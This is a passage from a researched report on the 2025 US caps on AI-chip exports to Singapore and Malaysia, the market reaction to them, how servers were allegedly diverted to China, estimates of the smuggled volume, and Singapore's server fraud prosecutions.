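Investors were less calm than the ministers. By 21 January, Malaysian construction stocks had lost RM7.48 billion in market value and the construction index had fallen 12.4%, according to a Maybank note cited in Focus Malaysia's *US AI data centre regulations spark sell-down in Malaysian construction stocks*. Maybank blamed uncertainty about the US rule.

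Later falls are harder to attribute to the caps. On 27 January DeepSeek's cheap and capable new model caused a worldwide sell-off, because investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many expensive chips. In Singapore, units of Keppel DC REIT, a trust that owns data centres, fell 7.9% that day. The Edge Malaysia's *YTL group is a casualty of AI selldown* describes the caps and the sell-off hitting YTL together. Maybank's figures are better evidence of the caps' effect because they predate the sell-off.

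AmInvestment Bank calculated that the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap would need only 116 megawatts of data-centre capacity, as Teo reported in *US chip rule could hamper data centre growth in M'sia*. Tenaga, the national electricity company, had 31 data-centre projects with a maximum demand of 4,700 megawatts. The other 4,584 megawatts were not necessarily at risk, because many of those projects would not use AI chips and some had American owners who could apply for a universal authorisation.

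RHB, another Malaysian bank, was more optimistic. It considered Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centres running, under construction or committed to be well under 7% of the 20.4 gigawatts in the United States. The share was actually about 6.9%, which left almost no room. RHB also used the wrong measure, because the limit applied to each company's AI computing power rather than to the electricity use of whole countries.

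American-owned projects had the best prospects. Sime Darby Property, a Malaysian developer, was building data centres for Google and expected RM7.6 billion from the leases over two decades. Its chief executive, Azmir Merican, said in March that the developer foresaw no problems, based on its communication with Google (Bernama, *Sime Darby Property Confident In Data Centre Expansion Despite US Semiconductor Tariffs*). He described the American companies as exempt, but Google would still have needed an authorisation and been bound by its 7% limit. Maybank pointed out that outsiders did not know how close these companies already were to their limits. RHB nevertheless expected little effect on the builders Gamuda and Sunway Construction, whose clients were likely to qualify (The Star, *Limited impact on data centre builders from chip curbs*, 2025).

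The property company Mah Sing was developing sites near Kuala Lumpur with Bridge Data Centres, whose majority owner was the American investment firm Bain Capital. An American shareholder was not enough by itself to exempt a company from the limits, and Mah Sing did not claim an exemption on that basis. It suggested that Malaysian companies could become validated end users if they met US standards.

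YTL Power was the most prominent local case. Its managing director, Yeoh Seok Hong, told the New Straits Times that the rule would not affect its plans (*Malaysian firms unfazed by US restrictions on AI chip exports*, 2025). He said Nvidia and the large American cloud companies were exempt, and that YTL was Nvidia's only non-American partner in Asia putting its latest chips on its cloud platform. This was a poor reason for confidence, because the rule gave Nvidia's partners no exemption and YTL could not have run chips for a universal validated end user.

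Hong Leong Investment Bank estimated that YTL's planned 100 megawatts of AI capacity equalled 140,000 H100s and said the company could apply to become a national validated end user, according to The Star's *YTL Power to benefit from US policy* (2025). The cap for companies with that status would have passed 140,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2026. Without it, even YTL's first 20 megawatts, or about 28,000 H100s by the bank's conversion, would have taken more than half of Malaysia's allocation. The bank thought YTL might also gain customers from Chinese-linked competitors.

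RHB also expected Chinese developers and their customers to suffer most. The caps changed little for companies with a Chinese parent, which had needed licences for these chips since October 2023. Other owners who wanted Chinese customers would have faced a greater change, because validated end users could not rent those customers chips to train the largest models.

The extent of this Chinese business is unclear. RHB reported in March that Tenaga saw no slowdown in projects or enquiries because most projects were unrelated to AI. RHB added that these projects came from Chinese or China-backed companies, according to Bernama's *Utilities Sector Outlook Remains Upbeat* (2025). In January, RHB had said most new AI data centres were American-owned. Both statements could be true, but Maybank found no clear split between AI and ordinary cloud data centres. An application for electricity does not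 show which chips a tenant will install.

Keppel DC REIT had less reason to worry. Loh Hwee Long, chief executive of the trust's manager, said on 24 January that 50,000 chips would still provide "quite substantial" computing power for inference, the main AI work in the trust's Singapore buildings. He expected training to go to Johor. JP Morgan analysts noted that the trust's large cloud customers were mostly American and that its buildings lacked the liquid cooling advanced AI servers often need, according to The Edge Singapore.

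There is little evidence that anyone abandoned a project. *Data centre jobs remain intact despite US export rules* (Salim, 2025) reported that Lee Chun Fai, the chief executive of the Malaysian builder IJM, knew of some paused projects but no cancelled ones. Even so, IJM's shares had fallen more than 20% since the start of the year.

### The argument over whether caps reduce diversion

As CSIS explained, American supporters of the caps reasoned that if nobody can police every company that handles chips, limiting the number entering a country leaves a smaller surplus that could reach China. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called the rule essential to curbing smuggling. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

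Supporters of the caps had other concerns besides smuggling. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic mainly argued that the United States should keep its lead in computing power, and a cap could help with that even if no one smuggled chips. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese AI companies. Nvidia, which called the rule "sweeping overreach", had an interest in selling more chips.

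Neither government published a detailed case against the caps, but both implied that the demand was legitimate and that a national limit would punish honest buyers. The Singapore researcher Adrian Ang criticised the caps more directly in *What Will Trump 2.0 Do?* (2025). He wrote that the rule would put South-east Asian countries at a disadvantage in developing and using the most advanced AI, and that local companies would have to cut supply-chain and technology ties with China to qualify for larger allocations.

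There was good evidence of legitimate demand for the chips delivered to Singapore. Tan said government checks showed that they were mainly used by major companies and the government itself. But another 21% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, over US$7 billion, came from sales billed to Singapore and delivered elsewhere. The government relied on Nvidia's explanation for these sales, which was that many customers used their Singapore offices to buy chips for products going to the United States and other Western countries. This was plausible because central billing is common among multinationals, but the ministry did not publish a breakdown by destination. Nine days after Tan's answer, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia.

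The billing figures also show a weakness in the supporters' argument. A cap on chips entering Singapore would not have covered chips that a Singapore company bought and had shipped directly to another country. Those would have counted towards that country's allocation, if the seller had declared the destination truthfully.

Statements by the two governments supported the claim that Washington could not rely on local checks. Singapore said it had no duty to enforce unilateral American controls, and Malaysia said it was committed to multilateral ones. Neither position implies bad faith, but a seller who broke only US law might have faced no charges in either country. A cap at least limits how many chips can be diverted in such cases.

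A cap reduces diversion by making chips scarce for everyone without a special authorisation. YTL's first phase could have used up half of Malaysia's allocation, leaving less for smugglers and other honest buyers alike. This scarcity would have caused most of both the benefit that supporters wanted and the harm that the host countries feared. The balance between them depended on how quickly BIS approved reliable companies, but BIS abandoned the rule before that became clear.

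For the same reason, the claim about diversion was plausible but untested. The four-month delay may even have encouraged the stockpiling that CNAS feared, because buyers had an obvious reason to order early.

A different objection came from Washington, where Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the limits would encourage about 150 countries to build computing systems without American chips. YTL and Mah Sing both hoped to keep using American chips, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because few companies could change suppliers in four months. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a compromise that would keep a tier system, treat major partners (it named India, Israel and Poland) better and do more to stop smuggling to China.

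### After Washington dropped the rule

Malaysia welcomed the end of the caps before it was official. On 8 May, after reports that Washington planned to lift them, Zafrul called the plan "good news" for the semiconductor industry, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US move to lift AI chip export curbs 'good news' for Malaysia* (2025). Bernama's *Miti welcomes US move to review AI chip export rules* (2025) reported that MITI supported "access to tech for responsible nations". Zafrul had good reason to respond warmly, because Malaysia was negotiating over a 24% US tariff and he was due to meet the US trade representative the following week.

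There is little record of Singapore's response. Gan briefed reporters on 16 May, three days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not mention it in his opening remarks, according to the ministry's *Transcript of Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Trade and Industry* (2025). He did say that the United States was keen to find ways to continue supplying Singapore with semiconductor technology, according to *Zero tariffs on pharma exports being discussed in S'pore-US trade talks* (2025), a Straits Times report that the Vietnamese business chamber VCCI republished.

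Malaysian analysts said more. The Star's *Data centre development remains favourable* (2025) reports that RHB said the decision would ease investors' fears of delays and cancellations, and recommended property, construction and utility shares. But RHB also said that news of data-centre investments had been consistently positive in previous months, despite the threat of the caps. If so, the decision removed a risk but may not have changed many plans.

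Later reports fit that reading. In June the Malaysian research firm MIDF found no evident slowdown or delay in data-centre projects, and contractors were still bidding for work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian data centres not impacted by Nvidia chip uproar* (2025). Bernama reported that Tenaga had recently agreed to supply up to 500 megawatts of renewable energy to DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS.

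YTL converted 80 of its 100 megawatts of AI capacity into colocation, in which customers rent space for their own servers. Choy (2025) reported in *Malaysia's data centre project pipeline unaffected by alleged Nvidia chip breach* that MIDF attributed the change to rising demand. The caps do not seem to have been the reason. The first 20 megawatts of AI capacity went ahead, with a launch due by August.

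The analysts still worried mainly about diversion. RHB warned that Malaysia could suffer if investigators implicated it in sending chips to China. MIDF called the end of the caps positive "for now" and pointed to reports that the Trump administration intended to restrict countries that had diverted chips, including Malaysia and Thailand, according to TechNode Global.

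## How chips are diverted, and estimates of the quantity

The diversion that worried RHB and MIDF usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. Until November 2026, a server maker needed no US licence to supply an ordinary company in Singapore or Malaysia. The order, invoice and shipping papers could all be properly completed even if the buyer planned to send the servers to China.

The most detailed public account of how chips are diverted comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to export servers to China without licences. One of them, a Taiwanese broker called Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company,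 denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, is a fugitive. No jury has heard the prosecutors' account, so the details of the case given below are allegations.

### The false end user

The scheme began inside the server maker Super Micro, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a South-east Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about US$2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.

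Super Micro's compliance staff were best placed to object, because they could see who had placed the order and could ask what the buyer did and where it would install the machines. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives gave them false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. They allege that a board member and a regional manager were behind the false story, which would make it hard for a compliance department to resist.

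Nvidia was one sale further from the end user. Its direct customers include server makers and distributors, and it relies largely on them to identify who will use the chips they buy.

### The warning signs BIS published

On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven red flags for sellers. Many concern the buyer's identity. A customer may have almost no online presence, refuse to disclose where its parent company is headquartered, or have an address close to that of a company on a US restricted list. Others concern the destination, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre named as the final recipient, or a data centre that cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. The last covers cloud companies that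 cannot confirm that their users are headquartered outside China.

Two of the flags are too broad to be much use alone. BIS told sellers to be wary of customers that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and of customers that had received some before then and bought far more afterwards. Together, these describe almost every company that has built an AI data centre in Johor.

Checking electricity works much better, because a server's power consumption is known and a seller can compare it with the site's supply. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At 2 kilowatts for each B200 and 1.4 for each of the others, the chips would need about 136 megawatts, over a quarter of the capacity YTL has planned at Kulai. Prosecutors say Company-1 could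 neither store nor use the quantities it was buying.

BIS advised suppliers to get written confirmation of a data centre's capacity and to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It recommended extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power about 7,000 H100s. It also suggested checking when a new customer was founded, who owned it and whether its business fitted the order. These checks were especially for buyers outside Country Group A:1, a US list based on membership of a multilateral export-control arrangement. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has joined that arrangement.

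Sellers do not have to follow the guidance, but ignoring it carries legal risk. BIS warned that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement. A seller that notices several red flags and ships anyway will find it harder to claim that it did not know the real destination.

The advice came late for the New York case. Prosecutors say at least US$510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, equal to about a fifth of what Company-1 bought over two years.

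### Companies in the middle

The intermediary gives the seller a customer in a permitted country. It may be a real business with a warehouse and staff, like Company-1, or little more than a name. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips for China and had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A supplier that checked the company's line of business would have had reason to question the order.

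Banks can notice where the money for an export comes from, which suppliers may miss. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors alleged that it had exported goods to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received its payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. Banks usually don't see what was shipped, however, and freight companies don't see the payment. A mismatch between payer and recipient also doesn't prove an offence, because companies often pay for goods that their affiliates receive.

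Chips can also be diverted through a chain of intermediaries. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive, to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies as a front for server orders that were really for Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, and for customers in China. In such an arrangement, the server maker could check its customer carefully and still know nothing about the company behind it.

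### Shipment under a false description

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. Prosecutors say a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand, according to EconoTimes.

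Freight companies and customs officers could notice diverted servers. A logistics company that repacks a server knows what it is handling, but it may be part of the scheme or may not know the rules. Customs officers open few boxes and mostly see a declaration that lists the description, weight, value and destination. An AI server also looks much like an ordinary one to anyone who does not know the model.

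American officers had little reason to stop some of the shipments as they left the United States. In the Los Angeles case, the goods were labelled for Singapore or Malaysia, and prosecutors accept that neither destination needed a licence at the time, so the papers appeared valid. The false statement became apparent only when the goods were shipped onward, by which time they were in another country's jurisdiction. Malaysia did not require a permit for the onward shipment until July 2025.

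CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, partly because they underestimate what smugglers can do by combining several tactics. Its proposals focus on the parts of the journey that the seller can control. The United States would certify distributors, require them to use approved logistics companies and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would help against a dishonest freight forwarder but would do less about Company-1, which allegedly received its servers through normal channels and then had them repacked.

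### Delivery and inspection

Once the servers are in China, the seller's last protection is to check that the declared buyer still has them. Prosecutors say the defendants tried to defeat these checks by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies. During an audit in August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there. According to EconoTimes's report on the indictment, one auditor was away from the site and staying with a buyer.

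The US Commerce Department later did its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. Prosecutors also say Sun posed as a law firm assistant while answering the inspectors' questions. Sun no longer disputes his guilt, but Liaw does, so the evidence that a conspiracy existed is stronger than the evidence about who led it.

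Dummy servers can pass an inspection that only counts boxes and reads serial numbers. A test that required the servers to run a program, or to respond over a network as BIS suggested in its January 2025 rule, would have exposed the dummies. But Company-1 could have said that the machines were in storage, which is plausible when a data centre is unfinished.

Nvidia sometimes inspects large installations too. According to press reporting that Epoch AI cites, a broker who called himself William arranged a US$120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

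Diverted chips are easier to see in China, where selling US-controlled chips is not illegal and dealers advertise for customers. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Journalists could talk to the sellers, but American investigators could not arrest them, and dealers often do not know which company first bought a chip.

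### US prosecutions

US prosecutors have charged 14 defendants in five cases, by EconoTimes' count on 1 December 2026. The cases include guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence. The New York case is by far the largest. EconoTimes dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the plea Freifeld found in the court record, and reports that the agreement covers four counts. Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and is in home detention until sentencing on 8 September 2027. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

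It is unclear how much of this case involved Singapore or Malaysia. When prosecutors announced the charges, they said only that Company-1 was in "Southeast Asia". The December charges link the case more firmly to Singapore through Megaspeed, but an order placed for a Singapore company may not have been shipped through Singapore.

The links are clearer in two smaller cases. Epoch AI estimates that the Los Angeles case involved about 1,600 H100s, worth around US$48 million at US$30,000 each. In the Tampa case, prosecutors said in November 2025 that the defendants had sent 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further shipments, which contained H100s and H200s.

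Other routes avoid both countries. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* described an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them through Thailand. In August, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Allegedly, 74 of the servers had reached China. Stricter checks in Malaysia could therefore move some of the trade elsewhere without reducing it.

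### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Singapore looked like the centre of the trade in Nvidia's accounts long before most of these charges. In its annual report for the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia attributed US$23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore, or 18% of its total, up from US$2.3 billion two years earlier. Sales billed to Singapore had grown tenfold while total revenue grew nearly fivefold, and they exceeded the US$17.1 billion billed to China and Hong Kong. The timing also encouraged suspicion, because the growth followed the first US controls of October 2022.

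These figures, like the quarterly ones Tan gave parliament, are based on where Nvidia sent the bill, and many customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue, or under US$2.6 billion, so at least US$21 billion of goods billed there went directly elsewhere.

This rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that nearly a fifth of Nvidia's products arrived in Singapore and a large share of them then left for China. But it does not establish where the products ended up. Nvidia distinguishes between the billing location, the shipping location and the end customer's location, which can all differ. For example, it might bill a company in Singapore and ship the chips to a factory in Taiwan, which would build them into servers for Johor, Malaysia. Nvidia's accounts would show a sale to Singapore and none to Malaysia.

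The shipping figure may also understate how many chips Singapore receives. If it covers only what Nvidia sends there, it leaves out chips that arrive later inside another company's servers. In that case, any estimate based on Nvidia's shipments, including the maximum of 11,700 chips for the third quarter of 2024, could be too low.

Nvidia has also said that 99% of the customers that use Singapore for invoicing are American, according to *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship* (kakashiii111, 2025), a blog post that questions the claim. Even if the claim is accurate, the remaining 1% matters because sales billed to Singapore are so large. The post puts them at US$9 billion in one quarter, and 1% of that would buy about 3,000 chips at US$30,000 each.

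A later change in Nvidia's accounts gives some support to the claim that American companies were behind much of the Singapore billing. Nvidia now classifies revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and has recalculated earlier years. The change lowered the share of revenue from customers outside the United States in the year to January 2025 from 53% to 41%, a difference of roughly US$16 billion. But this is a net figure for the whole world, so it also reflects companies that bill through other countries.

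The new method describes Nvidia's customers better, but it makes the accounts less useful for studying trade through Singapore, because an American company's Singapore invoices now count as American revenue. Neither method would identify a front company, since one can have its headquarters in Singapore or Malaysia.

### What customs statistics can show

Customs services do not count AI servers, which makes it hard to use trade statistics as a more direct test of diversion. Such a count could show whether Malaysia had imported far more servers than its data centres could hold, a surplus that would need explaining.

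Almost all countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. A bare processor falls under heading 8542 (integrated circuits), which also covers memory and the cheap chips in household appliances. A circuit board that carries a processor usually counts as a computer part under heading 8473. A complete server falls under heading 8471, which also includes laptops. Countries divide these headings further, but the shared codes do not separate Nvidia's products from others or controlled chips from uncontrolled ones. The same H100 can enter a country on a board under 8473 and leave it in a server under 8471.

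Malaysia's own industry also makes diversion harder to measure. The country packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, so large numbers of chips legitimately enter, gain value and leave again. Factories there also assemble electronic equipment for export. Malaysia would therefore send many processors to China even if nobody smuggled any.

Subtracting Malaysia's exports of AI servers from its imports does not reliably show how many stayed in the country. Suppose a company imports 1,000 servers and then sends them to China under a false description or without declaring them. The import appears under computers, but the export appears under another heading or not at all. The statistics then show 1,000 more servers in Malaysia, just as they would if the company had installed them there. Goods in simple transit normally do not enter a country's trade statistics at all. The value of trade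 is also a poor guide to the number of servers, because a server with B200s costs much more than an older one.

A single importer's records are more informative when they can be compared with an inspection. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's count of the company's equipment came to about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the gap could have causes other than diversion, such as chips still in storage or in transit.

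### Estimates of the total

Neither Nvidia's accounts nor customs data show how many chips are diverted in total, so researchers have estimated the number from criminal cases and reporting on the Chinese market. Early estimates were small. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China in 2023, and plausibly a few thousand. It thought most smugglers were independent entrepreneurs but expected larger and more organised operations later.

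By June 2025 CNAS had raised its estimate sharply. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS argued that large-scale smuggling was to be expected, because China had often obtained controlled American technology before with few penalties, and because American chips were better than the legal alternatives and easier to get in quantity.

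The calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI, which reused much of the method, gives 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities this uncertain, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. That gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, since the highest estimate is almost 60 times the lowest. Reporters can count shops fairly well, but they have to rely on dealers for sales figures, which dealers have reasons to overstate or understate.

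Epoch AI published the newest of these estimates in April 2026. It measures smuggling in H100 equivalents, so a B200 counts as more than two. Its median is 660,000 up to the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100 equivalents, median (90% range) |
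|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

These are Epoch AI's versions of the numbers, so the CNAS median differs slightly from the one CNAS published. The three estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its model. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

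For the other half of the model, Epoch AI listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that chips had left the legitimate supply chain. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted the total down for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and up for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, compared with 700,000 from the count of sellers.

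The correction for undiscovered smuggling greatly affects the estimate. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It had no direct evidence for these figures and drew on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true detection rate is 50%, this part of the estimate falls by half.

The list also depends heavily on Super Micro, which accounts for 141,000 H100 equivalents, and Megaspeed, which accounts for 111,000. Together they make up almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers, but the charges of December 2026 connect them, so some servers may be counted twice. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers had reached China, and allowed for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips had.

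Its final range is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only if their errors are independent, and these two rely on some of the same reporting. Epoch AI acknowledges that the servers reporters saw on sale in China in 2025 may include some from the Super Micro case.

None of the three gives a separate total for Singapore or Malaysia. Epoch AI's list includes four entries with a reported link to either country: Megaspeed, the equipment in Singapore's server fraud prosecutions, and the Los Angeles and Tampa cases. Together they add up to about 128,000 H100 equivalents, or 45% of the total across all the public allegations. Without Megaspeed, they add up to about 17,000, or 6%. How important the two countries are as a route therefore depends largely on the Megaspeed case, which is disputed, and on where Company-1 was.

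All of these figures cover chips that physically entered China. They leave out chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent, a practice that is generally lawful. They also mostly predate events that could have changed the quantity in 2026, including the arrests, the first legal H200 deliveries and Malaysian officers' seizure of AI servers in October.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia has denied that its chips are diverted on a large scale. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He said that the company's largest Blackwell systems weigh nearly two tons and that its customers know the rules and monitor themselves. In July, after the *Financial Times* reported that more than US$1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products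 made neither technical nor economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised ones.

The argument about weight applies to smuggling in luggage, but prosecutors describe pallets of ordinary servers moving by commercial freight. Lack of support is a disadvantage for buyers, but dealers' prices suggest that they accept it, since Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Huang's statement about evidence now looks the weakest of the three, because he made it in the same month that, according to prosecutors, Super Micro servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars were on their way to China.

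Nvidia nevertheless said on 30 November 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Huang was due to face questions about export controls in the House of Representatives the next day.

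## Singapore's server fraud prosecutions

Singapore's main criminal case over AI servers began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud.

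Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, are Singaporeans who were executives at Aperia, a group of technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese citizen who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and the cases were still pending. The cases will test whether Singapore, which does not enforce US export controls, can still punish people who lie to get around them.

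### The first charges

K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, gave the government's account at a media conference on 3 March (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He said the tip-off had not come from a foreign government and the United States had made no request. He said Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and the servers had then gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information because it had "no visibility beyond our borders".

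Shanmugam said only that the servers "may" contain Nvidia chips and items subject to US export controls. Press reports were soon worded more strongly. Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, wrote that the minister had said the servers "most likely" contained controlled items.

At that stage Shanmugam also said that customs declarations about the servers' final destination may have been inaccurate, in which case Singapore's own agencies would have been defrauded. But the prosecutors' charges name the suppliers as the victims. Customs officers were separately looking for possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, and police have not announced charges under either.

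On 6 March prosecutors identified Dell as the supplier in the first charge against Wei and Woon, and added a second charge concerning Super Micro. The two men allegedly told the suppliers in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. Li allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. Prosecutors also charged Li with using a company's bank account, without authority, to move money for Luxuriate Your Life.

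*New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reported that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were seeking help from police abroad. Li's lawyer objected to keeping him in custody while they did this, but the judge allowed another eight days.

A week later, prosecutors told the court that Wei's and Woon's cases involved about US$250 million and Li's involved US$140 million, for a total of US$390 million. At US$30,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy about 13,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the H100s that Singapore could have received under ordinary licences over three years if BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule. Prosecutors said they believed Wei had received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company involved in the case. The court offered the three men bail of S$600,000 to S$1 million.

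### More defendants in 2026

On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) dates this alleged conspiracy from November 2023 to February 2025, a longer period than the first charges covered.

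In July, prosecutors added a third supplier, Asus, to the case, charged four companies and accused Wei, Woon and Lim of money laundering. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house and received another S$3.2 million in his bank accounts. Lim and Woon allegedly received about S$1 million each.

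Those sums add up to about S$43 million, or 13% of the US$250 million (S$334 million) that prosecutors linked to Wei and Woon in 2025. The comparison is rough because the later charges cover a longer period and another supplier. But if the allegations are true, reselling the servers was very profitable for a few people.

Police issued an order barring anyone from disposing of the house and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) and other reports described the combined S$56 million as seized assets, but almost all of that is the value of the house, which police have not seized.

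Prosecutors also changed their account of what Li had said. In 2025 they alleged that he had named Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. In July 2026 they alleged that he had told Super Micro the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was its employee.

In November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen and a buyer further down the supply chain. He was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that these companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one for each transaction.

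News reports differ on the date and nature of these charges. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, dates them to 12 November and writes that they included one for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct, but does not explain the other 40. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) is dated 13 November. The Star's *Singapore court hands Chinese national 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips* (2026) also gives that date and reports that all 41 charges were for acquiring criminal benefits.

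AsiaOne also gives the later date, but wrote in one sentence that Shi had consented to fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) is more precise, reporting that Shi allegedly consented to money laundering by the two companies. By CNA's account, prosecutors are not accusing Shi of lying to a server supplier.

Boult (2026) reports in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* that the purchases were worth more than US$100 million and took place between May 2024 and February 2025. That total looks low for top-end servers. If each server had eight chips at US$30,000 a chip, 917 servers would cost about US$220 million. Either the real total was well above US$100 million, or many of the servers had fewer or cheaper chips.

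The table lists the charges as they stood on 13 November 2026.

| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the Aperia group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
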